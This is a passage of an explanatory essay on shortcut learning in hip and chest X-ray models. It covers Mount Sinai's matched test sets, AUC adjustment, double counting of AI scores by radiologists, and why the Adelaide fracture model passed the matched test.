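An example with invented numbers shows how changing the non-fracture films can expose a shortcut. A hospital has two X-ray machines. Scanner A, in the emergency department, took 1,000 hip films, of which 100 show a fracture. Scanner B, in the outpatient clinic, took another 1,000, of which 10 show a fracture. A program that scores films only by scanner gives every film from scanner A a 1 and every film from scanner B a 0.

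The table below compares the program's AUC on all 2,000 films with its AUC on a matched set. Both calculations count a tied pair as half. The matched set contains all 110 fracture films and 110 of the films without fractures, 100 from scanner A and 10 from scanner B, so that each fracture film is paired with one from the same scanner.

| Fracture film | Non-fracture film | Pairs, all films | Pairs, matched set | Which film scores higher |
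|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | Scanner B | 99,000 | 1,000 | Fracture |
| Scanner B | Scanner A | 9,000 | 1,000 | Non-fracture |
| Same scanner | Same scanner | 99,900 | 10,100 | Tie |
| **AUC** | | **0.72** | **0.50** | |

The program gets an AUC of 0.72 on all the films without examining any bone. In the matched set, the same proportion of fracture and non-fracture films come from scanner A, so the AUC is 0.50. If we had picked the 110 non-fracture films at random, only about half would have come from scanner A and the AUC would have stayed near 0.72. The drop therefore comes from balancing the scanners, not from the smaller number of films.

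A program that responds only to cracks would have the same AUC on both sets. For example, if it reports a crack in 80% of fracture films and 10% of the others, whichever scanner took them, its AUC is 0.85 on each set. This assumes that healthy hips are equally easy to recognise on both scanners, which may not be true in a real hospital.

### The four test sets at Mount Sinai

Badgeley and colleagues made four smaller sets from their 5,970 test films. Each contained all 207 fracture films and about the same number of non-fracture films, called controls. They picked the controls for one set at random. For the other three, they looked for controls that resembled the fracture films in age and sex, in all five patient variables, or in the patient and hospital process variables together.

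Nobody could find an exact match on so many variables, so the team measured how different two films were using Gower's dissimilarity, which can combine numbers with categories. In its standard form, a number such as age contributes the difference between the two patients divided by the range in the data, and a category such as the scanner contributes 0 if it is the same and 1 if it differs. The dissimilarity is the average of these contributions. If ages in the collection span 90 years, two patients nine years apart differ by 0.1 on age. If they also have the same sex and department but were X-rayed on different scanners, their dissimilarity on the four variables is (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 0.275.

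The team matched each fracture film in turn to the most similar non-fracture film still available, without replacement, so fracture films matched later might get a less similar control. There were about 28 candidates for every fracture film, which left plenty of choice. The published sets contain between 198 and 209 controls instead of exactly 207. The reason is unclear, but the difference is too small to matter.

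The AUCs below come from the 2019 article. The counts come from the 2018 preprint, in which the team chose the best operating point separately for each set.

| How the team chose controls | AUC | Fractures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
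| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The AUC on all 5,970 test films was 0.78, so picking controls at random made practically no difference, as in the example with two scanners. Matching on age and sex made no significant difference either. The AUC of 0.67 was significantly lower than the AUC with random controls (p = 0.003), and the AUC of 0.52 was significantly lower than on any other set. The preprint's text also gives 0.52, but its table gives 0.53, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.59.

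The model found about three-quarters of the fractures in every set, as expected, since the fracture films were the same and the operating points barely changed. Its false alarm rate rose from 23% among the random controls to 63% among the fully matched controls. The model scored people without fractures much like fracture patients when the two groups were similar and the hospital had handled them in a similar way.

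### Why matching on age and sex hid the problem

Fracture patients at Mount Sinai were older than the others, so the average age rose from 67 in the set with random controls to 75 after matching on age and sex. Two 75-year-old women can still differ in why they came to hospital and where they had their X-rays. One may have fallen that morning and gone to the emergency department, while the other may have an outpatient appointment for a hip that has been sore for months.

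Matching on age and sex left an imbalance in recorded falls. Staff had noted a recent fall for 19% of all the test films. If the random controls were typical in this respect, the share among the fracture films was about 45%. Among the controls matched on age and sex, it was about a third. The model could still use anything on the film that was associated with a fall, an urgent order or the emergency department's scanner.

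The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 can't be attributed to symptoms and body mass index alone, because matching on symptoms also balanced the two most-used scanners, which removed part of the scanner's influence.

Other researchers had matched patients only on demographics. They often have little choice because, as Badgeley and colleagues point out, the largest public collections of medical X-rays lack exposure details and hospital process variables. With such a collection, the Mount Sinai team would have stopped at 0.76 and had no reason to suspect the model.

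### Harder patients as another explanation

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their model "was predicting fracture indirectly through these associated variables." This is plausible because they had already found that the process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, which is more than enough to account for the model's AUC of 0.78.

However, matching also changes how difficult the controls are to classify. An 80-year-old who has fallen and cannot straighten her leg may have thin bones, arthritis or an old break, any of which could make it harder to rule out a new fracture. The program that labeled the films looked for acute fractures, so a healed fracture was presumably labeled a non-fracture. Radiologists might also make more mistakes on these controls than on random ones, but the team did not compare the model with radiologists on the matched films.

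The same model can score differently on a different mix of patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) reports that chest X-ray models had different true and false positive rates for different racial groups and for men and women. Resampling the test sets to correct for differences in population and disease frequency removed part of the gap.

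In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) compared matching with a method that keeps every film. They used discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays to estimate each patient's risk of a finding before the X-ray. For the matched test, they paired each film that had the finding with one that did not, from a patient with nearly the same risk. This kept almost all the positive films but only those negative films that came from higher-risk patients.

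For the other test they kept all the films and gave each a weight:

weight = P(label) / P(label given the risk)

The two scanners can illustrate this weighting, with the scanner in place of the estimated risk. Fractures make up 5.5% of all the films, 10% of those from scanner A and 1% of those from scanner B. Each fracture film therefore gets a weight of 0.55 (5.5/10) if it came from scanner A and 5.5 (5.5/1) if it came from scanner B. After weighting, the 100 fractures from scanner A count as 55, and so do the 10 from scanner B. The non-fracture films, weighted the same way, count as 945 for each scanner, so the program that recognises only the scanner again has an AUC of 0.50. Easy controls from scanner B still count, so this test is easier than the matched one.

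Wang and colleagues found that matching significantly lowered the AUC for all 13 findings. For a collapsed lung it fell from 0.879 to 0.722, and for fluid around the lung from 0.92 to 0.85. Weighting significantly lowered it for only six. The researchers suspect that matching had the larger effect because high-risk patients without the finding are especially hard to classify. Errors in the estimated risks used for weighting could also explain some of the gap. When they divided the patients by risk, the AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.90 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.81 in the highest.

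Some of the Mount Sinai drop could have the same cause, but probably not all of it. The chest models remained well above chance on matched patients, and many broken hips have visibly displaced bone, which unbroken hips do not, even when they are old and arthritic. A model that could really detect fractures should still have done somewhat better than chance.

Researchers could check this more directly by reversing the link between context and disease. If scanner B had the 100 fractures and scanner A the 10, the program that recognises only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.28. Patients who are harder to diagnose can lower an AUC towards 0.5, but they alone would not normally lower it below 0.5.

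*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) describes such a test for a chest X-ray model whose training data linked fluid around the lung to the patient's sex. The model had an AUC of 0.985 on validation films, 0.805 on films without the link and 0.458 on films with the link reversed. A version trained on rebalanced data scored 0.900 on the films without the link, so the difficulty of those films does not fully explain the first model's lower score. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the same chest task and adds scans of the retina. Badgeley and colleagues did not report a test set with the link reversed. Building one from 207 fracture films would have been difficult because it would need many fractures in patients of types that rarely have them.

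Matching on something that the disease itself affects, which epidemiologists call overmatching, can also remove real evidence. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that controls can become so similar to the cases that a real association looks weaker than it is, although leaving out a true confounder can bias the result even more in the other direction. A visible fracture could affect the two reading times, so if the Mount Sinai team matched on them, they may have favored controls that looked suspicious to hospital staff.

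### What pooling all the films does to the AUC

The AUC on a matched set can also understate how well a program detects cracks. Suppose a program gives a film two points for coming from scanner A and one point for a visible crack, and finds cracks as well as the program described earlier. Among films from the same scanner, its AUC is 0.85, which reflects its ability to detect cracks. On all 2,000 films the AUC rises to 0.88 because the scanner points help, but on the matched set it is only 0.79.

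This happens because the AUC still compares fracture films from one scanner with controls from the other. The model ranks those 2,000 pairs by scanner, whatever the bone looks like, and gets half of them wrong. With many scanners, departments and kinds of patient, such pairs could make up nearly all the comparisons. In an extreme case, a model could score every fracture film above its own matched control and still have a pooled AUC close to 0.5.

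Statisticians had described the problem years earlier. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulated a diagnostic marker that was equally accurate at two study centers but had higher readings at one of them. Pooling the patients made the marker look more accurate than it was when the centers had different proportions of cases, and less accurate when the proportions were equal. *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2008) had already said that adjusting for the matching variables was essential. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* (Fan, Pepe and Seymour, 2013) gave a simpler way to adjust for them and recommended adjustment in imaging studies.

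The adjusted AUC compares each case only with controls that have the same values of the matching variables. It matters most when a score is closely tied to those variables, as the Mount Sinai fracture score probably was. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, found that standard analyses of matched studies underestimated a marker's performance by itself, and that the bias could be severe when the marker was highly correlated with the matching factors.

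Badgeley and colleagues describe an ordinary AUC for each test set, without this adjustment, so 0.52 may understate how well the model separated a fracture film from its closest control. Counting how many of the 207 fracture films scored higher than their matched controls would give a rough estimate of that separation. The pooled figure still matters in practice, because a hospital that applied one operating point to patients like these would get the 128 false alarms, even if a better analysis could recover a faint fracture signal from the scores.

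### How exact the result is

An AUC of 0.52 with an interval from 0.46 to 0.58 is compatible with guessing, but also with a weak fracture signal. At 0.58, a fracture film would score higher than a control in 58 of 100 pairs. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 411 films in the fully matched set came from only 186 patients and the standard method for calculating the interval treats each film as independent. Even so, the model had lost most of its advantage over guessing, since its original AUC was 0.28 above chance and the top of the interval is only 0.08 above.

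Before matching patients, the team also filled in missing data. They estimated missing body mass indexes from the other variables, replaced other missing numbers with the median, and treated missing categorical values as a separate category. About a third of the films in the collection had no recorded department, so two films could count as alike just because neither had a department recorded. For technicians and radiologists, the team kept the three most common names and merged everyone else into one group.

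These shortcuts in the data processing would generally make the matching looser than it appears. Loose matching leaves some differences between fracture patients and controls, which would help a model that relies on context, so it could not easily cause the model's performance to fall to chance.

The test is much weaker evidence of which variable the model used. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when the team added the process variables to the matching together, and they reported no set matched on the scanner alone. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the hip model was no better than random after controlling for "factors like scanner type and manufacturer". But the matching also covered age, sex, body mass index, pain and falls, and the scanner's share of the effect is unknown. The team could have estimated it by matching on every other variable first and then adding the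 scanner, although matching on related variables such as the department would already have removed some of the scanner's effect.

A matched test also controls only for recorded variables. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a classifier that received only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, from a public collection of children's chest X-rays. It predicted pneumonia with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.992 within the training files, but 0.496 on the official test set. Matching the children on age or scanner might not have controlled for this signal at all. The result shows that the files contained a shortcut, but not that any image model had used it.

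Unrecorded variables are a greater concern when a model passes a matched test than when it fails one, because a model that passes may still rely on a variable that nobody matched. On matched patients, the Mount Sinai model had little performance left for an unrecorded variable to explain.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for a list of confounders by hiding the relevant anatomy and checking whether a model could still make the diagnosis. A chest X-ray model trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs, 0.47 when they showed only the lungs, and 0.91 when they showed everything in a rectangle around the lungs.

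The first two numbers look like clear evidence of a shortcut, but the third makes that evidence less clear. Some useful signs of fluid may lie just outside the lung outline, and an image cut to that outline looks unlike anything in the training data. For hips, researchers could cover the joint and see whether the fracture score still separated the two groups. If it did, the rest of the film would contain enough information for the prediction, but researchers still would not know whether that information came from the scanner, the position of the leg or the patient's build.

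### A model that could hardly detect fractures

The most serious reservation is that the matched test correctly exposed a poor fracture detector but provides little evidence about well-built ones. A fine crack could disappear when the team shrank the films or reduced each one to ten numbers, and differences between scanners dominated those numbers. The model also had only 572 fracture films to learn from, and its labels were imperfect. With so little information about the bone, the final regression had few ways to improve its predictions except by using context.

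Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge the small images, reduced features and imperfect labels as limitations, and suggest that the small number of fractures may have led the model to rely on context. They also cite work by Islam and colleagues in which a model for detecting an enlarged heart did badly with fewer than 50 positive examples and stopped improving at about 200. By that standard 572 fractures is not a small number, but shrinking an image can hide a crack in the femoral neck while leaving a shape as large as an enlarged heart visible.

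Noisy labels affect testing as well as training, because some of the 207 films labeled "fracture" may show no visible break. But this can explain only a small part of the result. If one in five of the fracture films showed no break, a detector that scored those films at random but was otherwise perfect would have an AUC of 0.90. For its AUC to fall to 0.58, the top of the interval, 84% of the fracture films would have to show no break.

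In reply to criticism that their design was weak, the team said they built it to compare many models, not to get the best performance. The design is reasonable for finding out which patient and process variables can be predicted from an X-ray, and for demonstrating that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set with little or no ability to recognise a fracture. It gives weaker support for the article's general title, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. The team did not report training a stronger network on the same films, so we can't tell from their experiment whether sharper images, better labels or more fractures would have been enough to make the model rely on the appearance of the bone.

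## Counting the same evidence twice

A fracture model that responds to signs of the patient's age or the emergency department's scanner can still be useful, because both help predict fractures. Badgeley and colleagues distinguish between a model that advises a doctor and one that acts alone, as researchers have proposed for eye screening in people with diabetes. They argue that a model acting alone can benefit from patient and process variables, whether or not anyone knows that it relies on them.

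A radiologist assisted by a model combines its score with the patient's history and their own reading of the film. If the score already reflects the history, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence counts the history twice. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a chest X-ray model's usefulness depends partly on whether it responds to visible signs of disease or to context that the doctor already has. They cite earlier work in which a model's apparent skill at detecting collapsed lungs came partly from patients who already had a chest drain and whose doctors did not need an alert.

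### A worked example

The calculation uses odds, so a risk of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called a likelihood ratio. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds converts them back to a risk. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* applies the same steps to heart attacks.

Suppose the risk of a hip fracture is 10% before anyone considers the patient's age or whether she fell. She is old and has fallen, which multiplies the odds by 3 and brings the risk to 25%. The model gives her X-ray a score that multiplies the odds by 8, but it has picked up signs of her age and fall from the image, so the 8 already includes the 3. The correct odds are 1/9 × 8, or 0.89, which is a risk of 47%. A doctor who multiplies by both numbers gets 1/9 × 3 × 8, or 2.67, which is a risk of 73%.

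The table adds three more invented cases. In each of them the score's factor again includes the effect of age and falls.

| Patient | Risk before the score | Score's factor | Correct risk | Risk if the doctor counts age and fall twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, has fallen | 25% | 8 | 47% | 73% |
| Older, has fallen | 25% | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Older, has fallen | 25% | 2 | 18% | 40% |
| Younger, no fall | 4% | 2 | 18% | 7% |

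A factor of 3 reflects only what the doctor already knew, so the risk should stay at 25%. A factor of 2 should lower the estimate, because age and the fall alone would have produced a 3, so the bone must look healthier than usual for such a patient. The doctor raises the estimate instead. The younger patient's X-ray contains strong evidence of a fracture, but the model has lowered the score because she looks like a low-risk patient. When the doctor lowers the estimate again for the same reason, the risk may seem too small to justify an MRI scan.

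Doctors don't usually consider the make of the scanner, but it can reflect their own suspicion of a fracture, since urgent patients are scanned on the emergency department's machine. If the model raises its score because it detects that machine, the increase will seem to confirm the doctor's suspicion even though it is based on it.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors working with a diagnostic AI, reports a more direct version of this. When the AI received the doctor's opinion first, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases, compared with 3% of another 29 when the AI answered first.

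### The Mount Sinai simulation

Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor with a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies the odds by a separate factor for each input as if the inputs were independent:

odds after = odds before × LR(image score) × LR(age) × LR(fall) × …

LR stands for likelihood ratio. The team reasoned that a doctor who cannot see how a model works cannot correct for the overlap between the image features and the other variables either, and so might combine the evidence in much the same way. For comparison, they trained a single multimodal model that could learn this overlap.

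| Variables used | AUC without the image | AUC, Naive Bayes with the image score | AUC, single model with image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and process | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The single model was significantly better in both rows (p = 0.01 and p = 0.004), but only by 0.02 and 0.01. Naive Bayes, the simulated doctor, also had a significantly higher AUC with the image score than with the same variables alone, even though the model that produced the score had performed no better than chance on fully matched patients.

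The improvement in AUC from 0.87 to 0.90 probably overstates how much the image added. The process variables alone had an AUC of 0.89, so the 0.87 for patient and process variables together was a rather weak baseline.

The gap between Naive Bayes and the single model is also an imprecise measure of double counting. Naive Bayes treats the scanner and its manufacturer as independent evidence, although one largely determines the other, so it could count some facts twice even without an image. It also received only one image score, while the single model received all ten image components. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

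### Errors that the AUC misses

The simulation didn't include decisions about whether to order a scan or operate, and the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a doctor mistakenly tripled everyone's odds, three patients with correct risks of 10%, 25% and 47% would have estimated risks of 25%, 50% and 73%. Their order and the AUC would stay the same, but a hospital that scanned everyone above 40% would scan two of the three instead of one.

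Detecting this error requires checking calibration, meaning whether about 73% of the patients with an estimated risk of 73% really have a fracture. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, one way of combining two images improved calibration without improving the model's ability to separate patients with and without a finding. In the same study, the written reason for the X-ray, which a radiologist would normally read before looking at the film, gave a higher AUC by itself than the two images did.

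Process variables can also stop predicting fractures when a hospital changes how it works. If it buys a new scanner for the emergency department and moves the old one to the outpatient clinic, the model may keep raising the score of every film from the old machine, although most of them now come from people with long-standing pain. If the model is autonomous, no doctor would be there to notice the mistake, so the argument that an autonomous model can safely rely on process variables holds only while patients keep going to the same machines. Age is more dependable because older people break their hips more often regardless of where the hospital puts its scanners.

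### How radiologists use a score

The largest experiment on this question used chest X-rays, not hip X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease in patients from a pool of 324. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the clinical history, or both. The researchers told them that the AI had learned from X-rays alone. Five chest specialists provided the reference diagnoses using both the X-ray and the history, so accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

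The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities did not significantly reduce the error, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its answers. The probabilities improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made them worse when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the estimates that radiologists gave for the same patient with and without the AI:

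log(reported odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

Updating is correct only if b and d equal 1 and the AI's factor counts only what its answer adds to the radiologist's own information. For our older patient with a score of 8, the factor would be 8/3, or 2.67. In the version that fitted best, radiologists made two mistakes that partly cancel out. They treated the full factor as independent evidence, but gave it little weight (b was 0.26 and d was 0.88).

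These weights come from chest findings, so applying them to a hip is only an illustration. With a score of 8, our patient's estimated risk would rise from 25% to 40%, below the correct 47%. With a score of 3, which adds nothing new, it would still rise to 34%, with about three points of the increase due to d. With a score of 2, it would rise to 31% when it should fall to 18%. Giving the AI little weight makes double counting less harmful, but a score that mostly repeats the context can still move the estimate the wrong way. In the experiment, treating the AI as independent would have moved the estimate the wrong way in 22.5% of the assessments, and in these cases the radiologists' average error was higher with the AI than without it.

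The experiment is weaker evidence for the problem that worried the Mount Sinai team. Much of the overlap probably arose because the radiologist and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. A hip model that responded only to fractures would also overlap with a radiologist, so removing shortcuts would not eliminate double counting. If the AI's answers had largely repeated the clinical history, they should have been less helpful to radiologists who had that history, but the researchers found no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023 as a working paper, without peer review.

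Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when such overlap does harm. They define it as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has:

overlap = pieces of evidence shared by the AI and the person / all pieces of evidence used by the AI

A person who correctly accounts for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's never does worse on average by receiving the AI's answer. For someone who treats the answer as independent, the effect depends on how much overlap there is. If there is little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one improves them. When the overlap is large, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better. The team assumed that people never learn to use the AI better, so these results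 do not predict outcomes in a particular hospital.

Their medical example shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease after one positive result and an 83.1% chance after two independent ones. If the doctor and the AI always responded to the same shadow on the film, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second positive result.

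### When doctors trust the score more

Radiologists may come to give AI more weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people use AI advice, also found that participants gave it too little weight, but its estimates suggest that they relied on it more when they thought it was accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the scans it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, so the drop does not show that they had become too trusting. But if radiologists gave a hip fracture score its full weight without allowing for the overlap, the estimate for our patient with a score of 8 would rise from 40% to 73%.

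Doctors sometimes follow a wrong suggestion even when they would have reached the right answer alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%.

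Two other experiments found smaller effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate, an effect that checking only how they read the images would have missed.

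### Separating the image from the history

Badgeley and colleagues suggest multimodal models to reduce double counting. Such a model could report how much of a patient's risk came from her age and how much from the film, and a doctor could then adjust for something the model left out. Their example is hormone replacement therapy in a woman past menopause. However, the film also contains signs of age, so the risk the model attributes to the film may still include some of the effect of age.

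Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the chest X-ray experiment, called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The experiment had found that it was usually best to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Dividing cases this way would prevent double counting, but a model that failed the matched test, like the one from Mount Sinai, would be a poor choice to work alone.

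Doctors also need to know what a score means. *Is a score enough?* warns that radiologists given a number without clear guidance will interpret it in different ways. For our older patient with a score of 8, the useful number is 2.67, the factor by which the score should multiply her odds of a fracture once the doctor has considered her age and fall. Researchers could estimate this factor by comparing how often people of similar age and history get that score when they have a fracture and when they don't. They would need to check the estimate again whenever the hospital changed its scanners or the way it assigned patients to them.

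## Why the Adelaide model passed the matched test

Matching made no significant difference to the Adelaide model's performance. Badgeley and colleagues took the model's existing fracture scores for its own test images and chose controls the same way they had at Mount Sinai. The AUC was 0.99 with random controls (95% interval 0.99 to 1.0) and 0.99 with fully matched controls (0.98 to 1.0; p = 0.14). Two of the model's developers co-wrote the article.

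Both AUCs round to 0.99, so the model ranked between about 0.5% and 1.5% of the pairs wrongly in each set. That share could have doubled after matching without changing the rounded AUC. Even then, it would have risen by at most about one percentage point, compared with 25 points at Mount Sinai, where it rose from 23% to 48%.

The article concludes that the Adelaide model did not depend on patient and process variables to predict fractures. The evidence is good for the variables tested, but the test covered fewer variables than the one at Mount Sinai.

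### What the matching could detect

The "fully matched" test at Adelaide matched on fewer variables than the one at Mount Sinai, where the records allowed matching on additional symptoms and process variables. The article's main text does not name the variables available at Adelaide. If the records were the same ones that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used in 2022, they lacked the exact scanner models, imaging parameters, race and ethnicity.

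Badgeley and colleagues say in their preprint that the available variables also had weaker links with fracture. Matching on a variable changes the AUC only if fracture and non-fracture films differ in that variable before matching. If two scanners each took half of the fracture films and half of the others, random controls would already be balanced, so matching on the scanner would not change the AUC, however much a model relied on scanner data.

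A model that relied heavily on the scanner would do badly on both sets, though. The earlier program, for example, gives a film two points for coming from scanner A and one for a visible crack. Its AUC would be 0.68 with either kind of control, because it would rank half of the pairs by scanner alone. A model with an AUC of 0.99 is unlikely to have relied heavily on anything unrelated to fracture in the test films, whether or not the hospital recorded it. The model could still have benefited from an unrecorded signal that was closely related to fracture.

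The patients' healthy hips limit how much such a signal could explain. Perhaps 300 of the roughly 3,000 non-fracture images showed the other hip of a patient with a fracture, and a model that responded only to things both hips share would score them as high as the fractures. Even if it ranked every other healthy hip below every fracture, its AUC would be only

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The Adelaide model's AUC was 0.994, so it probably also used something that differs between a patient's two hips. The obvious candidate is the break itself, but it could also be the position of the leg, because a broken hip often turns the leg outward. A model that relied on position would do worse on faint fractures that leave the leg straight, and matching on age or department would not reveal this.

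The Adelaide records include the department that ordered each film, so the team could compare the model's scores for healthy hips from the emergency department and from outpatients. Higher scores for the emergency patients would suggest a shortcut, although their hips may also be harder to judge.

### Two models with little in common

Badgeley and colleagues attribute the different results to differences in the training data and in the way the two teams built their models.

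| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Fractures among them | 572 | About 4,900 |
| Fracture rate in training | 3% | About 11% of images |
| Setting, training | Emergency, wards, outpatients | Emergency, wards, outpatients |
| Setting, test | Emergency, wards, outpatients | Emergency only |
| Labels | A program that read radiology reports | Surgical records and reports, with corrections by a radiologist |
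| Resolution | Whole film shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels at original resolution |
| Area shown | Whole film | One hip, cropped around the femoral neck |
| Network | Fixed features learned from photographs, reduced to ten numbers | 172-layer DenseNet trained on the X-rays |

The number of fractures probably matters more than the total number of images. Hip fractures differ in location, direction and displacement, so a network needs many examples to learn what they look like. The link between a scanner and fractures is much simpler, and a few hundred examples may be enough to learn it. The Adelaide model was trained on more than eight times as many fractures.

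The higher fracture rate may have had little effect by itself, since copying every healthy film three times would lower the rate without adding any information. But the rate also reflects who gets an X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that American emergency departments see more people with long-standing complaints, because the law requires them to evaluate everyone who comes and some patients can't afford care elsewhere. These patients are easy to distinguish from people who have just fallen, even without looking at the bone, so context is more useful to a model.

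The article reports that 4% of emergency patients at Mount Sinai had a fracture, and that this was a third of the Adelaide rate. That implies about 12% at Adelaide, which was the rate in the training and validation data from all departments. But Gale and colleagues reported 19% for Adelaide's emergency patients, so the two emergency departments differed more than the article suggests.

Only the test set was made up entirely of emergency patients, although the article also describes the Adelaide patients in general that way. In the 2022 count by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 47% of the films used for development came from the emergency department. Combining this with the 2017 fracture rates gives a fracture rate of about 6% for the other departments. A program that reported a fracture on every emergency film would have had an AUC of about 0.66 on the development data, so the department was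 a much weaker clue than a visible break.

Better labels also make shortcuts less useful. Oakden-Rayner explains in her thesis that networks tend to tolerate random label errors, but errors related to the diagnosis or the content of the image do more damage. The Mount Sinai labels probably contained such errors, since some films labeled "fracture" may have shown no visible break. Training on those films would have favored signals of the patient's age, the scanner and the urgency of the order. At Adelaide, the radiologist's corrections gave the network more real breaks to learn from.

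Resolution affects how much of the fracture remains visible. The Adelaide films were more than 3,000 pixels wide, and shrinking one to 299 pixels would reduce a crack five pixels wide to half a pixel. At 299 pixels, a model could still tell the two most common Mount Sinai scanners apart perfectly. Keeping the original resolution preserves more detail in the bone, but it also preserves the grain of the X-ray detector, so a model may rely more on the scanner too.

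Cropping removes clues from the edge of the film and also standardises what each image shows. The Mount Sinai films included frontal and frog-leg views, of one hip or both. For a frog-leg view, the patient bends the knee and lets the leg fall outward. Few people with a newly broken hip could tolerate this, so the view alone could suggest that a hip was intact. The Adelaide team used only frontal films and cropped each hip separately, so neither the view nor the number of hips could help the model.

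However, cropping the X-ray would probably not hide the scanner. At Mount Sinai, the scanner was still perfectly recognisable after averaging had diluted any signal confined to one corner, so its traces were probably spread across the image, including the bone.

The Adelaide team also tested networks that were pre-trained on photographs and given shrunken images. These reached an AUC of about 0.96 on the validation films, assuming the DenseNet did about as well on those films as on the test set. Shrinking and pre-training alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.78 at Mount Sinai. The small number of fractures, the labels and the reduction to ten numbers are more likely causes. These results are evidence only about accuracy, because Gale and colleagues did not run a matched test on those networks.

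The two models differ in seven ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Seven differences allow 128 combinations, and the researchers tested only two. Some differences may also matter only in combination. For example, sharp images may not help much when the labels are wrong. The researchers also tested each model only on films from its own hospital, so the matched tests differed too. Training the Adelaide network on the Mount Sinai films would have separated the effect of the design from that of the data. Retraining it on Adelaide films with only 572 fractures would have shown how much the number of examples mattered.

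### Covering the side markers

Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a more direct test of the effect of hiding one signal. Paul Yi and colleagues took 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands from a Stanford collection and trained three copies of the same type of network to separate normal from abnormal films. The first received the original films. The second received the films with a black box over the printed labels, which identify the side of the body or the radiographer. The third received only the labels.

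| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original films | 0.844 |
| Labels covered | 0.857 |
| Labels alone | 0.638 |

The labels alone predicted better than chance which films were abnormal. A radiologist also examined heatmaps for 500 test films. The network trained on the original films emphasised the labels in 89% of them. After the team covered the labels, the network emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91%.

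The labels were probably less important than the heatmaps suggest. A network that relied mainly on them is unlikely to have reached an AUC of 0.844, since the labels alone supported only 0.638. Covering them raised the AUC by 0.013, a small but significant gain (p = 0.02), according to Innovations Report's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels*. Perhaps the network had learned details of the training labels that misled it on new films.

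Yi and colleagues could not determine which part of the labels was the problem. It might have been the letter, the radiographer's initials or the marker's position. If it was the position, a black box over the marker would hide the writing but still show where the marker was. A tight crop around the bone, like the one at Adelaide, would remove most markers and any sign of where they were.

### Predicting beer from knees

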